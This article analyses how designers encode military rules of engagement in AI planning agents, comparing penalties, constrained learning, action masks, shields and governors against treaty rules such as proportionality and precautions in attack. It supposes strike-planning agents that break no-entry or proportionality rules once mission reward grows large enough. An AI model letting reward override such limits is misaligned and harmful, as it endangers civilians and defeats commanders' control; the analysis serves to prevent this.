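# Hard constraints and penalty terms for rules of engagement in planning agents

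## What does it mean to give a planning agent rules of engagement?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives in which a military authority sets out when, where and how its forces may use force. Armed forces write them for people. A staff reads the full order, and a soldier carries a short version on a card. A planning agent is software that chooses or proposes a sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as the routes, timing and weapons of an air strike. Its designers have to make the rules part of a computation, which they can do with a penalty for violations, a limit on how often violations occur, a filter on the available choices, or a separate check on the finished plan. These methods differ most in whether they allow a violation when the mission is valuable enough.

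### Orders inside the law

The order "Don't shoot until you see the whites of their eyes", which legend places at Bunker Hill in 1775, has the form of a rule of engagement because it sets a condition for using deadly force. A textbook chapter titled *Rules of Engagement* gives it as an early example, though it jokes that the order is too clear and too brief to qualify.

Modern rules are longer and come from higher up. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set, much of it secret, and may add rules for a theatre, a mission or a single operation. Subordinate commanders may add their own, but they must notify the Secretary if they tighten rules the Secretary has approved, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers. Elsewhere, national governments or the governing bodies of organizations such as the United Nations authorize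 the rules, according to the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified menu of model rules that any country can adapt. Commanders may restrict the rules they receive, but they must ask their superiors for any additional freedom.

The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, is the treaty and customary law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Rules of engagement are orders that combine this law with national policy and the needs of the operation, and they are not themselves part of it. Carswell (2014), then the Red Cross's delegate to the US and Canadian armed forces, writes in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* that professional forces treat the law as the outer limit of permissible conduct and consider their own directives to be mostly well within it.

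A government may set rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, for example by withholding a lawful weapon to avoid provoking an opponent or to keep world opinion on its side. Cole and colleagues list restrictions that a commander can add to the legal limit on civilian harm: a ban on any attack with foreseeable collateral damage, a ban on attacks likely to kill or injure children, and an order to disable a target that the law would let the force destroy. An order cannot make lawful what the law forbids, because the law also binds the authority that issues the order.

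US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth brought the distinction into public debate with a speech at Quantico against "stupid rules of engagement". In reply, Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the rules to a Russian nesting doll, in which the soldier's card fits inside the commander's rules, which fit inside the next commander's, and so on through as many as nine levels. A new administration can loosen the policy in those layers but not the law around them. This suggests that a designer should make one part of an agent's rule set easy to change, perhaps in the middle of a campaign, and another part impossible for anyone in the chain of command to change.

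Drafting conventions also differ on how to treat actions that the rules do not address. Cole and colleagues use a restrictive convention, under which a commander has no authority for such actions beyond self-defence. Under the US standing rules, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic until a supplementary measure restricts it, although certain weapons and tactics require approval from senior authorities first. A staff officer knows which convention applies, but a programmer has to specify it, because an unlisted action is forbidden under one convention and allowed under the other.

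Giving an agent rules of engagement can also mean either regulating the people who use it or constraining the software itself. Tobias Vestner, in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes rules for the users. These cover in which zone and for which tasks an operator may use an AI system, how closely to supervise it, and when to refer a decision upward. Other proposals put the rules inside the machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would execute them as machine-enforced clauses, and the *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) supplies a language-model planner with numbered rules, one of which forbids lethal force until sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Rules inside the machine can conflict with the objective it is maximizing.

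### What the agent maximizes

Four terms from planning and reinforcement learning are enough to describe the problem. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including positions, fuel, known threats and weather. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* is the rule, often a trained neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The *reward* is the number designers build the agent to maximize. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the policy toward the actions that earned more reward.

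Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximizes the reward *in expectation*. If plan $a$ leads to outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that outcome earns reward $R_i$, the expected value of the plan is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \sum_i p_i R_i$$

That is, weight the reward of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, built a planner of this kind for air strikes. Its state is the context of the mission, and its action is a complete course of action (COA), a candidate plan that specifies when to suppress the air defences, which routes to fly, which weapons and decoys to use, and under what condition to press the attack. Standing down is one of the COAs it can generate. For every mission, the researchers record a reward and a separate cost, which is 1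 if the mission broke a limit and 0 if it did not. Adding the two into a single number would leave the agent unable to distinguish a broken rule from a somewhat less successful mission.

Designers have five main ways to bring a rule into this picture:

- A *penalty term* subtracts an amount from the reward when the agent breaks the rule.
- *Constrained reinforcement learning* maximizes the reward subject to a limit on the average rate or amount of violation.
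- An *action mask* gives forbidden actions zero probability before the agent chooses.
- A *shield* uses a model of what can happen next to block actions that could lead to a violation.
- A *governor* is a separate rule-based layer that checks a proposed action against explicit rules and can suppress it.

### Three plans and one test

Suppose a strike planner has three plans and one rule, which is that forces may not enter a specified area. Cole and colleagues print a template for this kind of rule, with blanks for the drafter to fill in. The direct route to the target runs along the edge of the closed area, and on one flight in five, enemy fire forces the aircraft into it.

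| Plan | Expected reward | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 100 | 0.2 |
| Detour | 70 | 0 |
| Standing down | 0 | 0 |

The rewards depend only on success against the target and include no penalty for the breach. The direct route earns 100 whether or not the aircraft strays, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 100 = 100. An agent that correctly maximizes expected reward takes the direct route because the rule is not part of the reward.

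With these figures, a designer could use any of the five encodings to make the agent take the detour, so seeing the agent take it is only weak evidence about how the rule is encoded. The encodings lead to different choices when the stakes change.

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every admissible plan must meet whatever reward a violation would bring. To test whether a rule is one, we can multiply the value of the mission by a factor $k$, so that the direct route is worth $100k$, the detour $70k$, and standing down still 0. We keep the probabilities and the encoding the same, whether the encoding is a penalty, a limit or a list of blocked actions. If the agent switches to the direct route at any $k$, however large, then it will break the rule once the mission is worth enough. If it never switches, the rule is a hard constraint.

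The direct route's advantage over the detour is $30k$, which exceeds any fixed number once $k$ is large enough. The test is harsher if bad weather closes the detour, because obeying the rule then means giving up the entire mission and getting nothing instead of $100k$.

No real mission has unlimited value, and the test would lose some of its force if designers could cap mission value in advance. But they choose the encoding before they know what values users will later enter, and a commander who badly wants a target is likely to rate it highly.

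The law of war has dealt with a version of this problem. From the late nineteenth century through the Second World War, Germany maintained that military necessity could override specific rules of war, a doctrine known as *Kriegsraison*. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, excerpted in the *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), records that the war crimes tribunals after 1945 rejected it. "Military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules", one of them held. The reasoning in the Manual is that states already allowed for military needs when they wrote the rules, so a belligerent cannot bring in necessity again as an excuse for breaking them. The American statesman Elihu Root, whom the Manual quotes, had made a different point in 1921. A belligerent is the sole judge of its own necessity, and so a rule that gives way to necessity gives way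 whenever breaking it looks advantageous. A planning agent with a price on its rules is in much the same position, since one calculation both measures the need and grants the exception. (Some rules of war do contain an express exception for imperative necessity. For those, a rule that never yields would misstate the law.)

A hard constraint can allow some risk. Bagci and colleagues limit the violation rate to 5% in each scenario. At every $k$, and regardless of the mission's value, this limit rules out the direct route, which has a 20% risk, and would allow a plan with a 4% risk. They distinguish it from two other things called "constraints": a condition that planners can check before the aircraft take off, and a limit on the violation rate averaged over scenarios. The averaged limit is much looser. A plan with a 20% risk meets a 5% average if three other, equally frequent missions have no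 risk of violation.

Passing the test doesn't make an agent useful, either, since one that always stands down would pass. Bagci and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from such an agent's violation record alone whether it failed to find an acceptable plan or no such plan existed. Standing down is also a safe fallback in the example only because the force can choose not to strike. Under the US standing rules, unit commanders have an obligation as well as a right to defend their units, so a unit under attack could break the rules by doing nothing.

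### Wrong rules and wrong facts

An agent can pass the test at every $k$ and still do what the authority meant to forbid, because someone wrote the rule badly or because the agent has the facts wrong. Neither problem involves a trade-off, and making the rule stricter doesn't fix either one.

A programmer can encode the wrong version of the no-entry order. Cole and colleagues also print one with exceptions, for instance for aircraft in distress or acting in self-defence. If the authority meant that version and the programmer encoded the bare one, the hard constraint would work as built, and the agent would keep even a burning aircraft out of the closed area. Rules about areas and distances are still the easy case. Many rules depend on "hostile intent", and Cole and colleagues warn that no checklist of indicators can settle conclusively whether someone has it. Carswell describes a long dispute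 over who counts as a member of an armed group. The Red Cross proposed the criterion of a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting fighting role in the group. Some military lawyers found this too narrow, and a UN special rapporteur thought it might reach too far. A programmer who has to define "member" for a machine must take a side in that dispute, and none of the five encodings helps with the choice.

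The test supplies the 0.2 and the zeros in the table, but a real agent has to estimate them from maps, sensors and simulations, and also has to identify what it is looking at. In a case Carswell cites from NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo and Serbia, aircraft bombed a refugee convoy because the attackers mistook its civilian vehicles for military ones. An attacker with an absolute rule against striking civilians could make the same mistake, because it would apply the rule according to what it believes the target is.

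No finite number of trials without a violation would show that the detour's true violation rate is zero. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 such trials to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit in at most 5% of its executions.

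## Which rules of war are absolute, and which require weighing?

A hard constraint suits a rule that must hold however valuable the mission is, and only some rules of war are like this. The most detailed treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, mainly for wars between states. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States signed it but never ratified it. According to Just Security, the United States still considers the duty to take precautions in attack part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Some of the Protocol's rules are flat prohibitions, some have written exceptions, and some require an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

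### Prohibitions that no gain can lift

Article 51(2) forbids directing attacks at individual civilians or the civilian population. Article 40 forbids denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means winning the enemy's trust in a legal protection in order to betray it, for instance by pretending to surrender. None of these articles makes an exception for valuable targets. Article 51 also forbids attacking civilians in reprisal for the enemy's own crimes.

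The definitions of these rules limit what they forbid. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Decoys and camouflage are lawful ruses, so the air-strike planner that Bagci and colleagues built may use decoys but may never plan a false surrender. A programmer can write limits like these into the definition of the forbidden act and still treat the ban as absolute, because they depend on facts about the person or the ruse, not on how large the military gain would be. The ban on denying quarter needs particular care in a planning agent, because an agent that stops only when every defender is destroyed would come close to denying quarter without anyone having ordered it.

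### Exceptions written into the rule

Article 12 protects civilian hospitals and other medical units at all times, but they can lose that protection under Article 13 if someone uses them, outside their humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and protection ends only if the warning goes unheeded. Under Article 13, harmful acts do not include the presence of armed guards, light weapons that staff carry to defend themselves and their patients, small arms taken from the wounded, or soldiers who are there for medical reasons.

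An ordinary hospital is off limits no matter how valuable the mission is, because a hospital loses its protection only if people use it for harmful acts and ignore a warning to stop. The rule therefore works as a hard constraint, but the software needs more than a list of forbidden targets to apply it. The agent has to record whether someone gave the warning, when the time limit runs out, and whether the harmful acts stopped.

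Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. A nuclear station loses this special protection only if it supplies power in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. To establish the last condition, a planner has to look beyond the station for other ways to cut off the power and find that none is feasible, so a planner that searches badly will conclude too readily that the exception applies. When the exception does apply, the ordinary rules on civilian harm remain in force.

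### Rules that require weighing

Proportionality is the main balancing rule. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm that is not excessive can be lawful, and CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, writes that such collateral damage does not violate international law.

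Both the civilian harm and the military advantage being weighed are forecasts. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in west Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused had he known. The legal test depends on the harm an attacker could expect beforehand, so the death toll alone does not settle whether the strike was lawful.

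Cole and colleagues put the weighing at step ten of an eleven-step checklist for attacks. The officer first confirms the authority to attack and checks the list of forbidden targets, then establishes that the target contributes to the enemy's military action and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Failing any of these four steps ends the process, however valuable the target. If the officer expects civilian harm, he or she considers whether orders allow any, whether a less harmful target would do, what precautions are feasible and whether to give a warning. The officer then judges whether the remaining harm is excessive.

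The proportionality rule weighs incidental harm against military advantage, so an agent that accepts more incidental harm for a more important target is not necessarily breaking it. But the agent's reward may include speed, fuel saved or a commander's personal rating of the target, while only a concrete and direct military advantage counts in law. Designers should keep reward and legal advantage separate, and test the agent by raising the reward while holding the legal advantage fixed. If the agent then accepts an attack it had rejected as excessive, it is letting reward override the rule. Deciding whether an attack is excessive requires weighing, but once an attack is judged excessive, it is prohibited as firmly as perfidy.

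A proportionate attack can still be unlawful, because Article 57 requires all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimize it. Suppose either of two bombs would destroy a bunker, but one is expected to kill ten civilians and the other two. Even if ten deaths would not be excessive, the attacker must use the second bomb where feasible. An agent that checked only proportionality would accept either. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, described such a precaution to Defense Daily. Iraqi forces in northern Iraq had put anti-aircraft missiles next to mosques, so he had his aircraft carry 500-pound bombs made of inert concrete.

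Article 57 also requires the attacker to pick the objective that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage. This is close to a lexicographic ordering, which ranks plans by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties.

Deciding what is "feasible" also takes judgement. Carswell recounts the dispute over NATO's decision in 1999 to fly above the range of Serbian missiles. The altitude protected the aircrews, but critics thought lower flights might have protected civilians better. It was unclear whether the safety of the attackers' own forces counts as military advantage, and how much extra risk to a crew still counts as feasible. Carswell thought neither side had an irrefutable case.

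### The depot and the market

Suppose an agent gives every attack the score

$$S = A - \lambda C$$

where $A$ is the gain, $C$ is the expected number of civilian deaths, and $\lambda$ is the number of points it deducts for each death. Standing down scores zero, so the agent attacks whenever $S$ is positive. It has two options. It can bomb an ammunition depot, with ten expected deaths among people who live nearby, or it can bomb a crowded market so that enemy soldiers desert to look after their families. Both have a gain of 100 and ten expected deaths. Assume also that ten deaths would not be excessive for this depot and that no gentler method is feasible. The law then permits the attack on the depot and forbids the attack on the market.

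Both attacks score $100 - 10\lambda$, so the agent accepts both if $\lambda$ is below 10 and rejects both otherwise. No value of $\lambda$ makes it accept the lawful strike and reject the massacre, because the formula has no term for what the attack is aimed at.

A designer could set the gain from attacking the market to zero, on the grounds that terror is not a military advantage. That gives the right answer here, but only because the designer applied the ban on attacking civilians when choosing that number. The approach also fails when killing civilians would bring a concrete advantage, as it might if the targets were an arms factory's workers asleep in their homes.

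A flat ban on any plan with expected civilian deaths makes the opposite mistake. The agent rejects the attack on the market, but also the one on the depot and probably those on most targets in a town, where expected deaths are rarely exactly zero. Deptula argues that such a ban would also give enemies a reason to surround themselves with civilians. A government may still adopt such a ban as policy, but it then belongs with the orders that a commander can later lift. To represent the law, the agent needs both a ban on attacks aimed at civilians and a separate proportionality test for attacks that this ban allows.

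### Can anyone put a number on "excessive"?

The Protocol gives no number or ratio for "excessive". Carswell, a former military lawyer, describes the altitude decision as a difficult judgement about the value of aircrew and aircraft relative to civilian lives and homes. He attributes the disagreement to perspective. If he is right, a programmer who picks a ratio has adopted one side's perspective. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a related habit of treating the certainty an attacker needs, including about facts that enter the proportionality test, as a fixed threshold.

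For several years the US military used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of civilian casualties an operation could risk without approval from senior leaders, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air war against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the idea dated back to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. A drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later the regional headquarters, US Central Command, held a conference to set limits in advance. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later it depended on the target, and was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

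Gersten came to think that no number can account for the confusion and split-second timing of combat, and that proportionality should remain a commander's judgement. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and now advises the Dutch organization PAX, objects to the inputs. His team relied on old census figures, and he says the military does not compare predicted deaths with actual ones. The Pentagon dropped the cutoff values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful.

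Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that without a number, or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm, though he gave no figures. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the non-profit CNA, saw the gap between predicted and actual harm as a reason to measure how accurate the estimates are, and he thought doing so was practical.

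These speakers are officers and advocates arguing about a management tool, and none of them offers a legal definition of "excessive". Their objections are convincing against using a number to decide whether an attack is lawful, because a strike below the cutoff can be excessive if the target is worth almost nothing, and a strike above it can be lawful. But the cutoff determined who had to review the plan, and the objections are weaker against that use. Even then, review helps only if the reviewer sometimes refuses. Gersten recalled asking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for authority to risk 15 casualties and getting it "100 times out of 100".

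Software that approves or rejects attacks applies some limit on collateral damage, even if its designers never wrote one down. Designers can set this limit explicitly, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin did with a table of permitted collateral damage, or they can have the agent stop and pass its estimate to a person. Combining the two seems more sensible. Killing 100 civilians to hit two snipers is clearly excessive even without an exact ratio, so the agent could reject extreme cases like this itself and refer the rest to a person.

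### Orders that a named authority can change

The cutoff values were orders, and the authorities could change them during a campaign. In the autumn of 2015, the Pentagon began letting the commander of the war against Islamic State approve more of the strikes that might kill civilians, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Central Command had previously decided the riskier ones. A strike that needed Central Command's approval in the summer might not have needed it in the winter, although the law was the same. An agent that treated the threshold as a ban would refuse strikes that it should refer to a higher authority.

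Geographic limits can change in the same way. In sample messages that Cole and colleagues print, a naval commander enforcing sanctions requests additional permission to use force against anyone who interferes and to enter a neighbouring state's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. The superior grants the first request but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action, which an agent could not have learned from the ships' sensors.

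Each message repeats every rule in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest one. An agent could update its rules in the same way, but it would need to read each message carefully. In the sample reply, the opening explanation lists rule 20C as authorized, but the list below it correctly gives 20D. A staff officer would probably notice the mistake, but a program that read only the explanation would grant a permission the force already had.

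Superiors can also authorize a rule but "retain" it, so that it has no effect until a named commander activates it for a particular case, period or area. In the same fictional operation, the local commander retains the rule on disabling fire, and the multinational commander above retains the rule on boarding non-compliant ships. An agent therefore has to know who is giving an approval as well as what it covers. Vestner writes for the Lieber Institute that rules of engagement usually specify who may change which parameters at each level of command.

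Commanders' orders sometimes repeat legal protections that commanders have no power to remove. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon has since replaced, gives the US commander for each region authority to approve a no-strike list, which includes medical sites. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, commanders may also use rules of engagement to reinforce legal protections, such as those for religious and cultural property. If a commander deletes such an order, the legal protection remains, so the agent needs a record of where each rule comes from.

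Weapons-control orders, used mainly in air defence, set how sure a crew must be before it fires. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly, according to Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at confirmed hostile targets, and under "weapons hold" only when under attack or on a formal order. A change from tight to free therefore allows the crew to fire at unidentified aircraft, but it does not change the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian.

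These restrictions normally don't limit self-defence. Cole and colleagues report that some nations let commanders restrict it, though the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* states that the rules never do. Their menu of rules includes one that permits only non-deadly force. Force in self-defence must also be proportional, and they warn readers not to confuse this with proportionality in attack. The self-defence test compares the force used with the force needed to stop the threat, so a programmer can't use one function for both tests. Under their scheme, an uncrewed aircraft would presumably count as property, so a threat to it would not justify deadly force in self-defence unless its loss put people in danger.

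Positive duties require someone to act. The duties to verify a target, give a warning and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful apply only to a force that is planning or carrying out an attack, so an agent can meet them by standing down. But Article 10 requires care for the wounded and shipwrecked, to the fullest extent practicable and with the least possible delay, and an agent in a position to help could break that duty by standing down.

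| Rule | Logical shape | Exceptions | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on civilians (Article 51(2)) | Categorical prohibition | None, but civilians lose protection while taking a direct part in hostilities | No commander; only states, by treaty |
| No denial of quarter (Article 40) | Categorical prohibition | None | No commander; only states, by treaty |
| No perfidy (Article 37) | Categorical prohibition | None; ruses fall outside the definition | No commander; only states, by treaty |
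| Protection of civilian hospitals (Articles 12 and 13) | Prohibition with a built-in exception | Harmful acts, after an unheeded warning | No commander may loosen it; orders may be stricter |
| Protection of nuclear power stations (Article 56) | Prohibition with a built-in exception | Regular, significant and direct military support that only an attack can end | No commander may loosen it; orders may be stricter |
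| Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) | Balancing test that ends in a prohibition | None once the expected harm is excessive | No commander may loosen it; orders may be stricter |
| Precautions in attack (Article 57) | Duty to minimize harm | Measures that are not feasible | No commander may loosen it; orders may be stricter |
| Care for the wounded (Article 10) | Positive duty | Care that is not practicable | No commander; only states, by treaty |
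| Geographic limit | Prohibition, with or without listed exceptions | Those in the order, such as distress | The issuing authority or its superiors; subordinates may only tighten it |
| Weapons-control order | Permission that depends on identification | Under "hold", an attack on the unit or a formal order | The issuing authority or its superiors |
| Approval threshold for civilian harm | Duty to refer the decision upward | Approval from the higher authority | The authority that set it, such as the Pentagon in the war against Islamic State |
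| Self-defence | Retained permission; for some nations also a duty | Force beyond what the threat requires; national limits | National authorities and, in some nations, commanders |

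## Can a penalty ever be large enough to work as a prohibition?

The formula in the depot and market example failed because it had no term for what an attack was aimed at. An order not to enter a closed area avoids that problem, since software can check whether an aircraft crossed its boundary. Suppose the designer of the three-plan strike planner subtracts a penalty of $K$ points whenever the aircraft enters the area. Whether the agent obeys then depends on the size of $K$.

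### The exchange rate

Take two plans with expected rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ and violation probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, where plan 1 earns more and carries more risk. With the penalty, their expected scores are $R_1 - Kp_1$ and $R_2 - Kp_2$. The agent prefers the safer plan when

$$R_2 - Kp_2 > R_1 - Kp_1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K > \frac{R_1 - R_2}{p_1 - p_2}$$

The penalty $K$ has to exceed the extra reward divided by the extra probability of breaking the rule. The direct route earns 30 more than the detour and adds a risk of 0.2, so $K$ must exceed 30/0.2 = 150. At $K = 200$, the direct route scores 100 − 40 = 60 and the detour scores 70, so the agent takes the detour. At $K = 100$, the direct route scores 80, so the agent flies it.

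| Situation | Extra reward | Extra risk | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 0.2 | 150 |
| Bad weather closes the detour | 100 | 0.2 | 500 |
| Direct route worth 1,000 | 930 | 0.2 | 4,650 |
| Direct route has a risk of 0.001 | 30 | 0.001 | 30,000 |
| All rewards multiplied by $k$ | 30$k$ | 0.2 | 150$k$ |

The last row is the test for a hard constraint, and any fixed $K$ fails it. A penalty of one million keeps the agent off the direct route only until $k$ reaches about 6,667.

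The fourth row is less intuitive because the direct route is safer, yet deterring the agent from taking it requires a much larger penalty. A fixed penalty lets the agent trade risk for reward at a constant rate. With $K$ = 10,000, the agent accepts a risk of up to 0.3% for an extra reward of 30, and up to 30% for an extra reward of 3,000. If the authority meant "never", the agent must also refuse the 0.1% risk, which requires a penalty 200 times larger than the one that stops it from taking the 20% risk.

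A designer could try to limit in advance how much a plan can gain and how small its risk of a breach can be. If no plan can earn more than 1,000 points above standing down, and every plan that risks a breach has at least a 0.001 probability of causing one, then any penalty $K$ above one million works as a prohibition. The designer can enforce the first limit by capping the scale on which commanders rate targets. The second limit is an assumption about the world, and it is false if the planner can choose how far from the boundary to fly, because the planner can then make the risk arbitrarily small.

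### Penalties that arrive late

Many agents *discount* the future by multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step they have to wait for it. Suppose the strike planner collects its reward when the bomb hits, and the aircraft strays into the closed area 20 steps later, on the way home. Valued at the moment of the strike, the penalty is only $\gamma^{20}K$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is about 12% of $K$, so $K$ has to exceed about 1,234 instead of 150. If the breach comes 50 steps after the strike, $K$ has to exceed about 29,100.

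Only the delay has changed, so a designer who tested the penalty on short flights could find that it fails on long ones.

### Why a finite penalty can be enough

Despite this arithmetic, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that for a broad class of control problems, some finite penalty does enforce a rule completely. They study systems in which each action has exactly one result. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever entering a failure state. An aircraft that is outside the closed area but flying toward it too fast to turn away has already left the kernel.

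They assume that once the agent leaves the kernel, failure follows within at most $T$ steps. Then there is a threshold $p^*$ such that, for every penalty above it, all optimal controllers stay safe wherever safety is still possible. These controllers also earn as much as any safe controller could. For a system that moves in discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is

$$p^* = \left[ R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}$$

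The first term is an upper bound on the reward the agent could collect after leaving the kernel, where the best available rate is $R_U$. The second compares the best reward for a step that leaves the kernel, $R_{\text{out}}$, with the worst reward for a step that stays inside, $R_{\text{in}}$. The third, $V_{\min}$, is the expected return of the best safe policy from the worst safe state. Dividing by $\gamma^{T}$ compensates for the delay before the penalty arrives.

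The threshold is finite because an agent that leaves the kernel is certain to fail and so incurs the full penalty, reduced only by discounting. The extra risk in the exchange rate is therefore 1. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, because a safe controller never incurs them.

Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and it gains a point per unit of time while falling off the near edge, so the reward favours jumping. With the settings in their plots, their formula requires a penalty of about 4.4 for a fall that lasts one unit of time and about 295 for a fall that lasts five. The longer fall needs a larger penalty because the robot gains more points on the way down and the crash comes later. They conclude that when one bad state leads inevitably to another, a designer should penalize the first. For the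 strike planner, that would mean applying the penalty when the aircraft can no longer turn away.

The size of the penalty needed depends on the reward as well as the delay. In a second example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned one point per step for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, the penalty had to reach 111 before the values of all the doomed states fell below those of the safe ones. With a reward that discouraged high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to reach 136. When the satellite earned a point only at the target orbit itself, a penalty of 1 was enough, and any positive penalty would have worked.

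Designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, as Massiani and colleagues acknowledge, because they would have to know the kernel, the time to failure and the best rewards on each side of the boundary. They can guess high instead, but every term in the bracket is an amount of reward, so a user who multiplies all the rewards by $k$ also multiplies the threshold by $k$ and may raise it above the guess. The theorem gives a penalty for a given reward, so it does not help a designer who has to fix the penalty before users enter their values.

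The satellite's target-orbit reward suggests a solution, which is to give no reward for a mission that breaks the rule. When outcomes are certain, this removes any reason to break it. It fails in the three-plan example because the direct route still earns 100 on the four flights in five that stay outside the area, so its expected reward is 80, compared with 70 for the detour.

### What chance does to the result

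Massiani and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that their theorem carries over to systems with random disturbances if designers replace the viability kernel with a stricter set, the *invariance kernel*. This set contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances do. If it is empty, they recommend limiting risk instead and expect penalties to make the agent's performance worse. Before takeoff the set is not empty, since the agent can stand down. Once the aircraft is flying near the closed area, no state qualifies, because a strong enough gust or an engine failure could push it into that area from any position.

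*The Oversight Game* (2025) contains a result that does allow for chance. It concerns an AI agent that can ask a human for oversight, where asking and overseeing both have costs. A finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe if each unsafe policy breaks the rule with at least some fixed probability $\eta$. The penalty has to exceed

$$\frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}$$

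where the numerator is the cost of asking and overseeing at every step. As in the exchange rate, the probability of a violation is in the denominator. With a total cost of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty has to exceed 500 if $\eta$ is 0.2 and 100,000 if $\eta$ is 0.001. If the agent can choose policies with ever smaller risks, no such $\eta$ exists and the result does not apply.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, set a different goal. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible, which may still be well above zero. To achieve this, they replace the ordinary reward in unsafe states with the *Minmax penalty*:

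$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of a task. The *controllability* $C$ is the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of a safe ending, so it measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects that probability. The more chance determines the outcome, the smaller $C$ is and the larger the penalty has to be.

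For a single choice between the direct route and the detour, $D$ is 1, $C$ is 0.2 and the rewards are 70 and 100, so the formula gives −30/0.2 = −150, the same ratio as in the exchange rate. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present this figure as an exact threshold, but here any reward below −50 for a breach already makes the detour the better plan. If the agent can also stand down, the formula is undefined, because standing down carries the same zero risk as the detour and $C$ becomes zero.

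Their experiments show that minimizing risk doesn't always eliminate it. In a grid world, the agent started next to lava, and a random move sometimes replaced the one it chose. As random moves became more likely, the agent learned a larger penalty but also fell into the lava more often, because no policy could prevent every slip. In a harder simulation, a robot had to reach goals among hazards. An agent that learned its own penalty crashed far less often than agents trained with two constrained algorithms whose permitted cost was zero, though it earned less reward.

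Their learning algorithm sets the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. If the rewards grow by a factor of $k$ and the agent trains again, the penalty grows with them, so it can still work as a prohibition when a fixed penalty would have become too small. But it then depends on estimates of the rewards and, where outcomes are random, of how much the agent can affect the risk. The theory also covers only violations that end the task, whereas an aircraft that enters a closed area usually keeps flying.

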